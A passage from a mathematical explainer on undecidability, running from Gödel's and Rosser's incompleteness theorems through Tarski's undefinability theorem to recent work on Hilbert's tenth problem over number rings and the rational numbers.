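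Suppose a program decides a set. A number is a *yes-record* for n if it encodes a complete run of the program on n that ends in yes, and a *no-record* for n if the run ends in no. Checking whether a number is such a record is a finite calculation, which Q can reproduce. The obvious formula for the set is "x has a yes-record". If n is in the set, some number is a yes-record for n, and Q proves that it is. But if n is outside the set, Q may be unable to prove that n has no yes-record, because it cannot always rule out strange objects like a and b.

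A slightly longer formula solves the problem: "x has a yes-record, and no smaller number is a no-record for x". If n is in the set, it has a yes-record and no no-records, so Q can prove the formula for n by checking the yes-record and the numbers below it. If n is outside the set, it has some no-record r. Q proves that every object is either one of the numbers 0, 1, …, r or greater than r. Q also proves that none of the numbers up to r is a yes-record for n, and that anything greater than r has the no-record r below it. So Q refutes the formula for n.

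### The diagonal proof

Let T be any consistent theory that contains Q, and list all the formulas whose only free variable is x as F₀(x), F₁(x), F₂(x), …. Putting n into Fₙ(x) gives the sentence Fₙ(n). Let D be the set of all n for which T does not prove Fₙ(n).

Suppose that T is decidable. Then D is decidable too, because to find out whether n is in D, we write down Fₙ(n), apply the decision procedure for T and reverse the answer. Some formula therefore represents D in Q. It also represents D in T, since T proves everything that Q does. This formula has only one free variable, so it is in the list. Let k be its number, and consider whether k is in D:

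- If k is in D, then T proves Fₖ(k), because Fₖ represents D. But by the definition of D, T does not prove Fₖ(k).
- If k is not in D, then T proves ¬Fₖ(k), because Fₖ represents D. But by the definition of D, T also proves Fₖ(k), so T is inconsistent.

Both cases are impossible, so T is undecidable. Smith presents a version of this argument from a 1952 book by the logician Andrzej Mostowski and calls the theorem "elegantly unifying", because it covers truth as well as provability.

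The proof does not require T to be axiomatizable or its theorems to be true. Q is therefore essentially undecidable, meaning that no consistent extension of it is decidable. This applies to Peano arithmetic, to consistent extensions of Q with false axioms, and to *true arithmetic*, the theory of all sentences true in the natural numbers. True arithmetic is complete but undecidable, and every complete axiomatizable theory is decidable, so true arithmetic is not axiomatizable.

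The undecidability of Q also gives another proof that first-order logic is undecidable, because Q has finitely many axioms, so a decision procedure for pure logic would also decide Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this proof to Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson (1953). Myhill, in *Solution of a problem of Tarski*, showed that some axiomatizable, essentially undecidable theories contain no essentially undecidable theory with finitely many axioms.

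Pure logic is undecidable but not essentially undecidable. In the language of arithmetic, we can add the axiom ∀x ∀y (x = y), which means there is only one object. Every equation is then true, and a program can evaluate any sentence.

### From undecidability to Gödel's sentence

Every consistent axiomatizable theory that contains Q is undecidable. It is therefore also incomplete, because if it were complete, we could decide any sentence by searching for a proof of it or its negation. This is Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem* in its modern form. Adding axioms cannot make such a theory complete if the new theory is consistent and a program can recognise its axioms, because the theorem then applies to the new theory too.

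The argument shows that some sentence is independent without identifying one. Gödel constructed a specific one in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. He starts from the fact that mathematicians had formalised large parts of their subject, so that proofs follow "a few mechanical rules". We can encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so checking a proof becomes a calculation, which Q can reproduce.

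We can obtain Gödel's sentence by describing the set D directly instead of assuming that T is decidable. If T is axiomatizable, there is a formula of arithmetic meaning "no number encodes a proof in T of Fₓ(x)", which is true of exactly the numbers in D. If this formula is number g in the list, then Gödel's sentence G is F_g(g), and T proves that G is equivalent to "no number encodes a proof in T of G".

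Suppose T proves G. Then some number encodes the proof, and T can prove that it does, so T proves that G has a proof. But that statement is equivalent to ¬G, so T proves both G and ¬G and is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then T proves that some number encodes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T proves this separately for 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number. This does not make T inconsistent. For example, if we add the axiom ∃x (x = Sx) to Q, the new theory proves that some number is its own successor and refutes this for each particular number, but it is consistent because its axioms hold in the structure with a and b. To exclude such cases, Gödel assumed that T is *ω-consistent*, which means that it never proves that some number has a property while refuting this for each particular number.

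The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about the common description of G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable, because the proof uses only the equivalence in T of G and a statement about G's number. G's unprovability is relative to T, though it is often misunderstood as absolute. A theory that has G as an additional axiom proves it in one line. If T is consistent, G is true, because no number encodes a proof of it in T. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from such examples that no machine can match the human mind, but to know that G is true we also have to know that T is consistent.

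### Rosser's improvement

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that ordinary consistency is enough if we replace G with a different sentence. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent in T to "if a number encodes a proof of R, then some smaller number encodes a proof of ¬R". We can construct R the same way as G.

- If T proves R, let p be the number of a proof. Since T is consistent, no number below p encodes a proof of ¬R, and T can check each of them. So T proves that p encodes a proof of R and that no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬R. This contradicts R, so T also proves ¬R and is inconsistent.
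- If T proves ¬R, let p be the number of a proof. T can check that no number up to p encodes a proof of R. Anything greater than p has a proof of ¬R below it, namely p. So T proves R and is again inconsistent.

We used the same device to represent decidable sets, but with yes-records and no-records instead of proofs of R and ¬R. That is why the argument from undecidability needed only consistency from the start.

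The first incompleteness theorem holds for theories even weaker than Q. Saitou and Noguchi proved a version in Lean for extensions T of the theory R₀. Apart from the laws of equality, the axioms of R₀ are individual facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6 and ¬(2 = 3), and a statement for each number that lists all the smaller ones. Their version assumes that T never wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists.

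### The second incompleteness theorem

G is of interest only within the proof, but the *second incompleteness theorem* gives an unprovable sentence that Hilbert's school wanted to prove. Let Con(T) be the sentence "no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1". For theories that contain Q, Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. The theorem states that if T is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q, then T does not prove Con(T).

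The first half of Gödel's argument shows that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. The proof carries out this argument inside T, so T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for this reasoning, but Q is not, because it cannot prove that any two proofs can be joined into one. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof needs induction only for formulas that assert the existence of a number with a checkable property.

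Hilbert had hoped to use elementary methods to prove that much stronger theories were consistent. But if Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove the consistency of those theories either. Von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and immediately understood its importance. That November, he wrote to Gödel that he had discovered a corollary, the unprovability of consistency.

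Con(T) may still be provable by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem also depends on how we express consistency. If we count a proof only when no smaller number encodes a proof of the negation of its conclusion, as in Rosser's sentence, then T does prove that 0 = 1 has no such proof.

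Some independent sentences do not refer to proofs. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that start with any number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. At each step, we replace every 2 with 3 (then every 3 with 4, and so on), subtract 1 and write the result in the new base. The sequence starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 takes more than 10¹²¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach 0. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Yet even Q proves it for each starting number, because following one sequence to its end is a finite calculation.

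### Independent sentences in bulk

Undecidability guarantees infinitely many unprovable answers about which formulas are theorems, even for systems that look much simpler than arithmetic. *Undecidability in Relevant Logic* (Knudstorp, 2026) gives an example, TWJ⁺. It is a *relevant logic*, a form of propositional logic that rejects conditionals whose parts have nothing to do with each other, such as P → (Q → Q). TWJ⁺ has only "and", "or" and "if … then", with eleven axiom patterns and two rules. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is strong enough for almost all of mathematics, but if it is consistent, it cannot settle for every formula whether it is a theorem of TWJ⁺.

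Knudstorp proves that TWJ⁺ is undecidable, using a problem about square tiles with coloured edges. For any finite set of tiles, there is a formula that is a theorem of TWJ⁺ exactly when copies of the tiles *cannot* cover an infinite plane with matching colours along every shared edge. No program can decide which finite sets of tiles can cover the plane this way.

Now assume that every formula ZFC proves to be a theorem of TWJ⁺ really is one. If ZFC left the status of only finitely many formulas unsettled, a program could decide TWJ⁺. It would look up the unsettled formulas in a table of correct answers and, for any other formula, search for a ZFC proof that the formula is a theorem or that it isn't. Since TWJ⁺ is undecidable, ZFC must leave infinitely many formulas unsettled.

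Every unsettled formula is a non-theorem, because any theorem of TWJ⁺ has a finite derivation, so ZFC can prove that it is a theorem. If we assume only that ZFC is consistent, there are still infinitely many non-theorems that ZFC cannot prove to be non-theorems, although it might wrongly prove that some of them are theorems.

Knudstorp also describes a specific formula that is a theorem of TWJ⁺ exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. Let M be a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts if it finds one. Logicians know how to construct a set of tiles that covers the plane exactly when M never halts, and the formula corresponds to this set. If ZFC is consistent, the formula is not a theorem, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it is not a theorem. Adding stronger axioms to ZFC would settle this formula and perhaps many others, but if the new theory is axiomatizable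 and correct about TWJ⁺, it still leaves infinitely many formulas unsettled.

### Decidable problems with unprovable answers

The converse fails, because a problem can be decidable even though some of its correct answers are unprovable. For example, whether ZFC is consistent is a single yes-or-no question, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. But if ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove which answer is right.

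Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, found an example in quantum physics with infinitely many possible inputs. The system is a square grid of identical particles, each interacting with its neighbours by the same rules. It is *frustration-free* if some state of the whole grid gives every interaction its lowest possible energy at once. For a grid of a given size, a program can check this by linear algebra. The problem is to decide whether the system is frustration-free for grids of every size.

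Let d be the number of independent basic states of a single particle. Shiraishi proves that the problem is decidable for each fixed d. The interactions are given by 2d⁴ matrix entries, and for each grid size, the system is frustration-free exactly when these entries satisfy certain polynomial equations. Together, the grid sizes give infinitely many equations, but by a theorem of Hilbert's, any infinite set of polynomial equations in finitely many unknowns has the same solutions as some finite subset. So for each d there is a cutoff size L(d), and a system that is frustration-free at this size is frustration-free at every size. A program with L(d) built in can therefore decide the problem by checking one grid.

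We can construct the unprovable case from tiles. Shiraishi assigns a basic state to each tile and gives extra energy to neighbouring tiles whose edges do not match. The system is then frustration-free exactly when the tiles can cover the plane. If we use the tiles for the machine M, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the system is frustration-free exactly when ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove that it is.

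The two results are compatible because Hilbert's theorem shows that a cutoff exists but gives no way to find it. For the value of d in the unprovable case, ZFC proves that there is a cutoff. For a program with a valid cutoff, it also proves that the program answers yes for this system. But it cannot prove that any particular number is a valid cutoff. Shiraishi also shows that no program can compute a valid cutoff for every d, so the problem becomes undecidable if d is part of the input.

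### Truth in the natural numbers

A formula A(x) *defines* a set of natural numbers if A(n) is true in the natural numbers exactly when n is in the set. This requires less than representing the set, because no theory has to prove anything. For example, the formula "no number encodes a proof in T of x" defines the set of numbers that encode sentences T does not prove, although no formula represents this set in T.

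*Tarski's undefinability theorem* states that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. The proof is again diagonal. Suppose a formula True(x) defines this set. A program can calculate the number of the sentence Fₙ(n) from n, so arithmetic can express the calculation. Some formula Fₖ(x) therefore means "Fₓ(x) is not true". Substituting k for x gives the sentence Fₖ(k), which is true exactly when it is not true. This is a contradiction, so True(x) cannot exist.

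The reasoning resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". In arithmetic there is no paradox, because the contradiction only refutes the assumption that we can define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic. We can define it in a richer language, such as that of set theory, but we cannot define in set theory which sentences of set theory are true.

Undefinability gives a short proof of incompleteness. If T is axiomatizable, some formula defines its theorems, but no formula defines the truths, so the two sets differ. If all the theorems of T are true, then some truth is unprovable in T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel discovered incompleteness in 1930 by noticing that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. He then worked hard to remove the notion of truth from the proof, because some philosophers in Vienna regarded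 that notion as suspect or even meaningless.

The set of true sentences of arithmetic is not semi-decidable either. If a program could list exactly the true sentences, we could decide whether any sentence A is true by waiting for A or ¬A to appear, but this set is undecidable. The same argument shows that no program can list exactly the false sentences.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians measure how far a set is from being decidable by the quantifiers needed to define it. Suppose that R is a condition on particular numbers that a finite calculation can check. The lowest levels of the *arithmetical hierarchy* are:

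| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | ∃y R(x,y) | Programs that halt when given no input |
| Π₁ | ∀y R(x,y) | Programs that run forever when given no input |
| Σ₂ | ∃y ∀z R(x,y,z) | Programs that halt on only finitely many inputs |
| Π₂ | ∀y ∃z R(x,y,z) | Programs that halt on every input |

Each further level adds another change between "there exists" and "for all". The Σ₁ sets are exactly the semi-decidable ones, since a program can try y = 0, 1, 2, … until R holds. By Post's theorem, a set is decidable exactly when it is both Σ₁ and Π₁.

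Each level is followed by a larger one. For any n ≥ 1, we can list the Σₙ formulas with one free variable and take the set of numbers m for which the mth formula is false of m. This set is Πₙ but not Σₙ, because for every m, it differs from the set defined by the mth formula in whether it contains m. The next level contains all the Σₙ and Πₙ sets, so it is larger.

Truth in arithmetic is above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If it were at one of the levels, a formula of arithmetic would define it, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every set in the hierarchy also reduces to truth. If A(x) defines the set, then n is a member exactly when the sentence A(n) is true, so a procedure that decides truth would also decide every set in the hierarchy.

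The theorems of any formal system, by contrast, form a Σ₁ set, and so do the valid sentences of first-order logic. Sorting the sentences of arithmetic into true and false is therefore much harder than sorting them into theorems and non-theorems. In other structures, truth can be easier to decide than validity. Tarski's procedure decides truth for the real numbers with addition and multiplication, but no procedure decides which sentences in the same language are valid.

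A device that could always determine whether a given program halts would decide theoremhood in every formal system, because we could use it to find out whether the search for a proof of a formula ever ends. It would also settle Goldbach's conjecture, since a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. But the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two has the form "for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are prime". A program can use the device to test each x in turn, but it never finishes if every test succeeds. To settle all statements of this form, we would need a stronger device that determines whether programs using the first device halt. Statements with more alternations between "for every" and "there is" would require still stronger devices, and no device in this sequence would decide the truth of every sentence of arithmetic.

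## Carrying undecidability from one theory to another

Presburger arithmetic becomes undecidable if we add squaring to it. Addition and squaring together define multiplication, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. For all natural numbers x, y and z:

z = x × y ⇔ (x + y)² = x² + y² + z + z

This equivalence lets us remove every multiplication sign from a sentence of arithmetic. If one product occurs inside another, we first give the inner one a name. For example, w = x × (y × z) becomes ∃u (u = y × z ∧ w = x × u), and we then rewrite each product separately. The new sentence is true in the natural numbers exactly when the old one is. A decision procedure for the theory of addition and squaring would therefore decide true arithmetic, which is undecidable.

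Even a predicate for "is a square number" is enough. The next square after x² is x² + 2x + 1, so y = x² exactly when y and y + 2x + 1 are both squares and no number between them is. Addition and this predicate therefore define squaring, and so they also define multiplication.

### Interpretations

An *interpretation* of one structure in another consists of formulas in the second structure's language. One formula, N(x), picks out the objects that stand for the objects of the first structure, and the others define the first structure's operations and relations. To translate a sentence, we replace each symbol with its definition and restrict the quantifiers, so that ∀x φ becomes ∀x (N(x) → φ) and ∃x φ becomes ∃x (N(x) ∧ φ). If the second structure has a decision procedure, we can decide any sentence about the first by translating it. We decided Presburger arithmetic for the natural numbers this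 way, by translating its sentences into sentences about the integers. It follows that if the first structure is undecidable, so is the second.

The natural numbers can be interpreted in the integers with addition and multiplication, even without a symbol for order. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), and no negative number is. The formula ∃a ∃b ∃c ∃d (x = a² + b² + c² + d²), abbreviated N(x), therefore defines the natural numbers within the integers. A sentence about the natural numbers is translated by restricting its quantifiers to numbers that satisfy N. For example, ∃x (x + 1 = 0) is false in the natural numbers but true in the integers, while its translation, ∃x (N(x) ∧ x + 1 = 0), is false in the integers. Because truth in the natural numbers is undecidable, truth in the integers is undecidable too.

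Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson (1953) extended the method from single structures to theories. They showed that a theory T is undecidable if Robinson arithmetic, Q, has an interpretation in at least one model of T. Q has finitely many axioms, so their translations can be joined in a single sentence A, together with the statement that the objects satisfying N include 0 and are closed under successor, addition and multiplication. Since A is true in a model of T, adding it to T gives a consistent theory. The sentences of arithmetic whose translations follow from T and A form a consistent theory that contains Q. A decision procedure for T would also decide this theory, because a translated sentence B follows from T and A exactly when T proves A → B. But Q is essentially undecidable, so T has no decision procedure.

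A *ring* is a number system whose addition, subtraction and multiplication obey the usual laws. The integers are a ring, so no procedure decides which sentences are true in all rings.

For groups, Tarski had to represent numbers in a structure that doesn't obviously contain any. A *group* has a single associative operation, with a neutral element and an inverse for every element. The permutations of the integers form a group whose operation is carrying out one permutation after another. Let t be the permutation that adds 1 to every integer. A permutation commutes with t (the order in which we carry them out makes no difference) exactly when it adds some fixed integer n to every integer. The permutation "add n" can therefore stand for the integer n, and combining "add m" with "add n" gives "add m + n".

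We can define divisibility too, because m divides n exactly when "add n" commutes with every permutation that commutes with "add m". For example, 2 does not divide 3, because the permutation that adds 2 to even numbers and leaves odd numbers unchanged commutes with "add 2" but not with "add 3". The least common multiple of x and x + 1 is x² + x, apart from a possible minus sign that a further condition can fix, so we can define squaring and then multiplication. The language of groups has no name for t, but anything we can prove from the group axioms about an unspecified element t holds for all elements, so we can replace t with a variable and put "for all" in front.

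The theory of groups is therefore undecidable. But Wanda Szmielew, another of Tarski's students, proved that the theory becomes decidable if we add the single axiom that all elements commute.

### Numbers that a formula can and cannot pick out

Tarski's procedure decides every sentence about addition and multiplication of real numbers, and the complex numbers are decidable too. Both structures are decidable even though they contain the integers, because no formula in their language defines the set of integers. In the real numbers, quantifier elimination turns any formula about x into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial changes sign only finitely often, so the formula is true on a finite collection of points and intervals, which the integers are not. In the complex numbers, a formula about x is true either of finitely many numbers or of all but finitely many,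 so it cannot define the integers either.

Adding the sine function to the real numbers makes their theory undecidable. We can define π as the smallest positive number whose sine is 0, and then x is an integer exactly when sin(πx) = 0.

The rational numbers lie between the integers and the real numbers, and it is not obvious which they resemble. Julia Robinson, who was also a student of Tarski's, answered this in 1949 by defining the integers in the rational numbers. Her definition starts with the formula

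R(a,b,k): ∃x ∃y ∃z (2 + abk² + bz² = x² + ay²)

A rational number n is an integer exactly when

∀a ∀b ((R(a,b,0) ∧ ∀k (R(a,b,k) → R(a,b,k + 1))) → R(a,b,n))

Every natural number satisfies this condition by induction. Negative integers do too, because k occurs only as k². To exclude a fraction n, we need values of a and b for which the assumptions hold but R(a,b,n) is false. For a = 1 and b = 3, the equation has a rational solution exactly when neither 2 nor 3 divides the denominator of k. The assumptions hold, because 2 = 1² + 1² gives a solution for k = 0, and adding 1 to k does not change its denominator. But the equation has no solution for k = 1/2, so 1/2 does not satisfy the condition. Other choices of a and b exclude the remaining fractions.

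The theory of the rational numbers is therefore undecidable, and since they are a field, so is the theory of fields. Robinson's definition alternates between "for all" and "there exists", and later ones are simpler. Jochen Koenigsmann found a definition in 2016 that uses only "for all", according to Sun (2026) in *ℚ∖ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 7 unknowns* (ℤ is the integers and ℚ the rational numbers). Under this definition, t is an integer exactly when a certain polynomial containing t is never 0, whatever rational values its other variables take. Sun reduced the number of those variables to seven.

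### Hilbert's tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem concerns a much smaller class of sentences, those of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0), where P is a polynomial with integer coefficients and the variables range over the integers. The undecidability of arithmetic does not settle this problem, because the formulas that describe a program's run also contain "for all", which is needed to state that every stage follows correctly from the one before.

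A set of integers S is *Diophantine* if there is a polynomial P such that n is in S exactly when P(n, x₁, …, xₘ) = 0 has an integer solution. The natural numbers are Diophantine by Lagrange's four-square theorem. So are the composite numbers, because n is composite exactly when n = (x + 2)(y + 2) for some natural numbers x and y. Every Diophantine set is semi-decidable. The *Davis–Putnam–Robinson–Matiyasevich theorem*, or DPRM theorem, states the converse, that every semi-decidable set is Diophantine.

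If we apply this to the set of halting programs, we get a single polynomial P such that P(n, x₁, …, xₘ) = 0 has a solution exactly when program n halts. A procedure for Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore solve the halting problem. One of these equations has a solution exactly when ZFC is inconsistent.

The proof took two decades. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, describe how Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson first solved a variant in which unknowns may also occur as exponents. It then remained to show that ordinary polynomial equations can define a function that grows exponentially, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich did this with the Fibonacci numbers. Later versions use *Pell equations* such as x² − 3y² = 1. Its solutions in positive integers are (2, 1), (7, 4), (26, 15), (97, 56) and so on, and we can write the nth as (xₙ,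 yₙ). They grow exponentially with n, but n does not occur in the equation. The key to recovering it is a fact about divisibility:

yₘ² divides yₙ ⇔ m × yₘ divides n

For example, y₂ is 4, so 16 divides yₙ exactly when 8 divides n. The first such value is y₈ = 10,864. A condition on the solutions thus gives information about their position in the sequence, and Matiyasevich's method uses this to define exponentiation.

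*Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (Larchey-Wendling and Forster, 2020) contains the first full computer-checked proof of the DPRM theorem. In *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations*, Bayer and David (2025) used another proof checker, Isabelle, to verify a construction that also limits the complexity of the equations.

Whether a program can decide if an equation has an integer solution depends on the number of unknowns. Equations with one unknown are decidable. If a₀zⁿ + a₁zⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ = 0 and neither a₀ nor z is 0, then |z| is at most |a₁| + … + |aₙ|, so a program only has to try finitely many integers. For z³ − 4z − 15 = 0 the limit is 19, and the search finds z = 3. Koymans and Pagano report that equations with two unknowns are widely believed to be decidable too. In *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns*, Sun (2026) proved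 that the problem is undecidable for nine integer unknowns, improving an earlier bound of 11. If the unknowns must be natural numbers, eight are enough for undecidability.

Nobody would ordinarily write down equations like these. Sun's explicit bound on the degree for nine unknowns is about 1.4 × 10³⁸. We can always reduce the degree to at most four by adding unknowns. We name each product, for example u = x² and v = ux, until every equation has degree at most two. A sum of squares is 0 only if each square is 0, so we can move all the terms of each equation to one side, square the results and add them to get a single equivalent equation of degree at most four.

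The DPRM theorem also yields a polynomial that produces the primes. Suppose that P(x, z₁, …, zₘ) = 0 has a solution exactly when x is prime. For natural numbers x, the polynomial (x + 1)(1 − P²) − 1 equals x when P is 0 and is negative otherwise, so its non-negative values are exactly the primes. Sun's version has nine variables.

### Rings of integers

Hilbert's question makes sense for any ring. To transfer undecidability from the integers to a larger ring, we need a Diophantine definition of the integers in that ring. A definition that contains "for all", like Robinson's, would turn a polynomial equation into a more complicated sentence, so it would show only that the ring's full theory is undecidable.

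Adding finitely many roots of polynomials with rational coefficients to the rational numbers gives a *number field*. For example, ℚ(√2) consists of all numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. The *ring of integers* of a number field consists of its members that are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In ℚ(√2), these are the numbers a + b√2 with a and b integers. Jan Denef used Pell equations to define the ordinary integers in many of these rings, but other rings needed a different kind of equation.

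Bjorn Poonen replaced Pell equations with *elliptic curves*, equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b whose right-hand side has no repeated root. We can add two points on such a curve by drawing a line through them, finding the third point where it meets the curve, and reflecting that point in the x-axis. If a curve has *rank* 1 over a field, every point with coordinates in that field is a multiple nP of a single point P, plus one of finitely many fixed points. The point nP can then stand for the integer n, as the solutions of a Pell equation do. Poonen proved in 2002 that if some elliptic curve with rational coefficients has rank 1 over both the rational numbers and a number field, the integers are Diophantine in that number field's ring of integers.

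The difficulty was to find suitable curves. It is easy to choose a curve that has a point of the required kind, which shows that the rank is at least 1. There are also methods for proving that the rank is at most 1, but they were hard to apply to curves chosen in this way. In 2024 Koymans and Pagano constructed a family of curves with a built-in point for which the upper bound depends mainly on the prime factors of

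n(m − a₁n)(m − a₂n)(m − a₃n)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are fixed, while m and n vary. A generalisation of the Green–Tao theorem on arithmetic progressions of primes allows m and n to be chosen so that all four factors are prime. This gave enough control over the rank to prove that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable for the ring of integers of every number field. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman proved the same result independently with a different construction.

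Earlier work by Kirsten Eisenträger implies that the result extends to every infinite ring whose elements can all be built from a finite set of them by addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the polynomials in x with integer coefficients. In a finite ring, a program can try all values.

Much larger rings can be decidable again. In the 1980s, Robert Rumely found a procedure for polynomial equations over the ring of all algebraic integers, which combines the rings of integers of all number fields, and Lou van den Dries extended it to the full theory. In *The first-order theory of the ring of integers of any abelian extension*, Mazur, Rubin and Shlapentokh (2026) prove undecidability for other rings, including those of some infinite extensions of the rational numbers. If every member of a field can be built from rational numbers and solutions of xⁿ = 1, the full theory of the field's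 ring of integers is undecidable. For polynomial equations alone, undecidability is known only for some of these rings.

### The rational numbers

The theorem about finitely generated rings does not apply to the rational numbers, because sums and products of finitely many fractions can have only finitely many primes in their denominators. In February 2026, Koymans and Pagano saw no clear strategy for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that this problem is undecidable too.

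Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, explain the strategy with a shorter argument that assumes three conjectures. They credit Thanases Pheidas with proposing to combine the main ingredients about 25 years earlier. Their argument gives polynomial equations containing t that have a rational solution for every integer t and for at most finitely many other rational numbers t. Excluding these exceptions individually gives a Diophantine definition of the integers.

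The integers again appear as points on an elliptic curve, y² = x³ − (3 − √2)²x. Each coordinate of a point has the form a + b√2, so it is given by two rational numbers, a and b. If we double every point on the curve, we get exactly the multiples nP of one point P. The equations have such a point nP as an unknown and hold exactly when t equals n.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues cannot compare t with n directly, because n is not a coordinate of nP, but they can compare remainders. Let ξ(nP) be −x/y, where x and y are the coordinates of nP. For suitable primes q, the ratio ξ(nP)/ξ(mP) leaves the same remainder as n/m on division by q. To express divisibility by q with equations, they use a condition Φ(b) that Pheidas had proposed. Every integer b satisfies it, and if a fraction satisfies it, each odd prime in its denominator occurs to an even power. So Φ excludes 1/3 and 2/27, for example. With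 these tools, equations can force many primes to divide t − n at once.

If t = n, this is no restriction, since every prime divides 0. Otherwise, suppose that t is a fraction A/B in lowest terms that is not an integer. All the primes then divide the nonzero integer A − nB, so their product cannot be larger than |A − nB|. The equations demand so many primes that this is almost always impossible. They write t⁷ as a sum of three numbers and, for each of these numbers u, require A − nB to be divisible by the primes that occur to an odd power in u, u − 1, u − 2 or u − 3, apart from a fixed finite set. The *abc conjecture*, which limits how often prime factors can repeat in whole numbers with a + b = c, implies that the product of these primes is at least roughly the square root of the size of u. If h is the logarithm of the larger of |A| and B, it follows that, up to constants,

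7h ≤ 6 log |A − nB| ≤ 6h + 6 log(1 + |n|)

and therefore h ≤ 6 log(1 + |n|). The equations impose the same requirement on numbers that describe the x-coordinate of nP, and the number of digits of this coordinate grows like n². This gives a second inequality, in which a positive constant times n² is at most 126 log(1 + |n|) plus another constant. Only finitely many n satisfy it. Since n limits h, only finitely many fractions t remain.

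Kozachinskiy and colleagues must also show that the equations have solutions when t is an integer, and for this they use two more conjectures. Dickson's conjecture, on when several linear expressions are prime at the same time, supplies the primes. The other conjecture concerns the Tate–Shafarevich groups of elliptic curves, which measure how far a curve's rational points can differ from what calculations with remainders suggest. It guarantees that every integer satisfies Φ.

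OpenAI's proof needs none of the three conjectures. It replaces the abc conjecture with an exponentially weaker bound and Dickson's conjecture with a version of the Green–Tao theorem. It uses a new theorem about elliptic curves, from a companion paper, in place of the conjecture on Tate–Shafarevich groups. A second companion paper, on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, supplies what is needed for the weaker bound.

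The proof shows undecidability without giving a single definition of the integers. Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, gave one a few weeks later without relying on either companion paper. They too represent integers by points and define multiplication from addition and squaring, by the same identity as in the Presburger example, but their last step is different. Their equations place a fraction q with denominator n in an interval so short that q is less than 1/n from an integer in it. The fraction must equal that integer, because different multiples of 1/n are at least 1/n apart.

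This definition also refutes Barry Mazur's conjecture that the rational solutions of a system of polynomial equations, together with their limit points, form only finitely many connected pieces. In the equation that defines the integers, the first unknown takes every integer value and no others, so there are infinitely many pieces.

Computers have checked the DPRM theorem, on which all these results depend, but it is less clear how much of the new work on elliptic curves has been checked. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. The figure doesn't show whether the theorem about the rational numbers is among that 42%.

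Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, proved that the problem is already undecidable for equations with 38 rational unknowns. Using only the best definition of the integers that Sun (2026) mentions in *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* would take 180, because each of nine integer unknowns would need 19 extra unknowns. Sun instead represents eight integers directly by points on an elliptic curve and adds eight auxiliary points that all the tests share. Each of the 16 points takes two rational unknowns, and the equation needs six more.

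For other number fields, as opposed to their rings of integers, the answer is only partly known. Sun proved undecidability for ℚ(√2), ℚ(√3) and ℚ(√6), again with 38 unknowns, and conjectures that it holds for every number field. Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, proved undecidability for every field obtained by adding one square root to the rational numbers, provided that the abc conjecture holds over that field.

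## Decidable and undecidable logics

Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable even though it only allows "there exists" quantifiers in front of a single equation. Such restrictions on form often help more in pure logic. No procedure decides all of first-order logic, but many procedures decide *fragments* of it, which allow only certain kinds of formulas.

### Sorting sentences by their quantifiers

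Every sentence is equivalent to one in *prenex form*, with all its quantifiers at the front. For example, ∀x (Px → ∃y R(x,y)) is equivalent to ∀x ∃y (Px → R(x,y)), which has the pattern ∀∃. A star stands for zero or more quantifiers of one kind, so ∃\*∀\* covers all prenex sentences in which every ∃ comes before every ∀.

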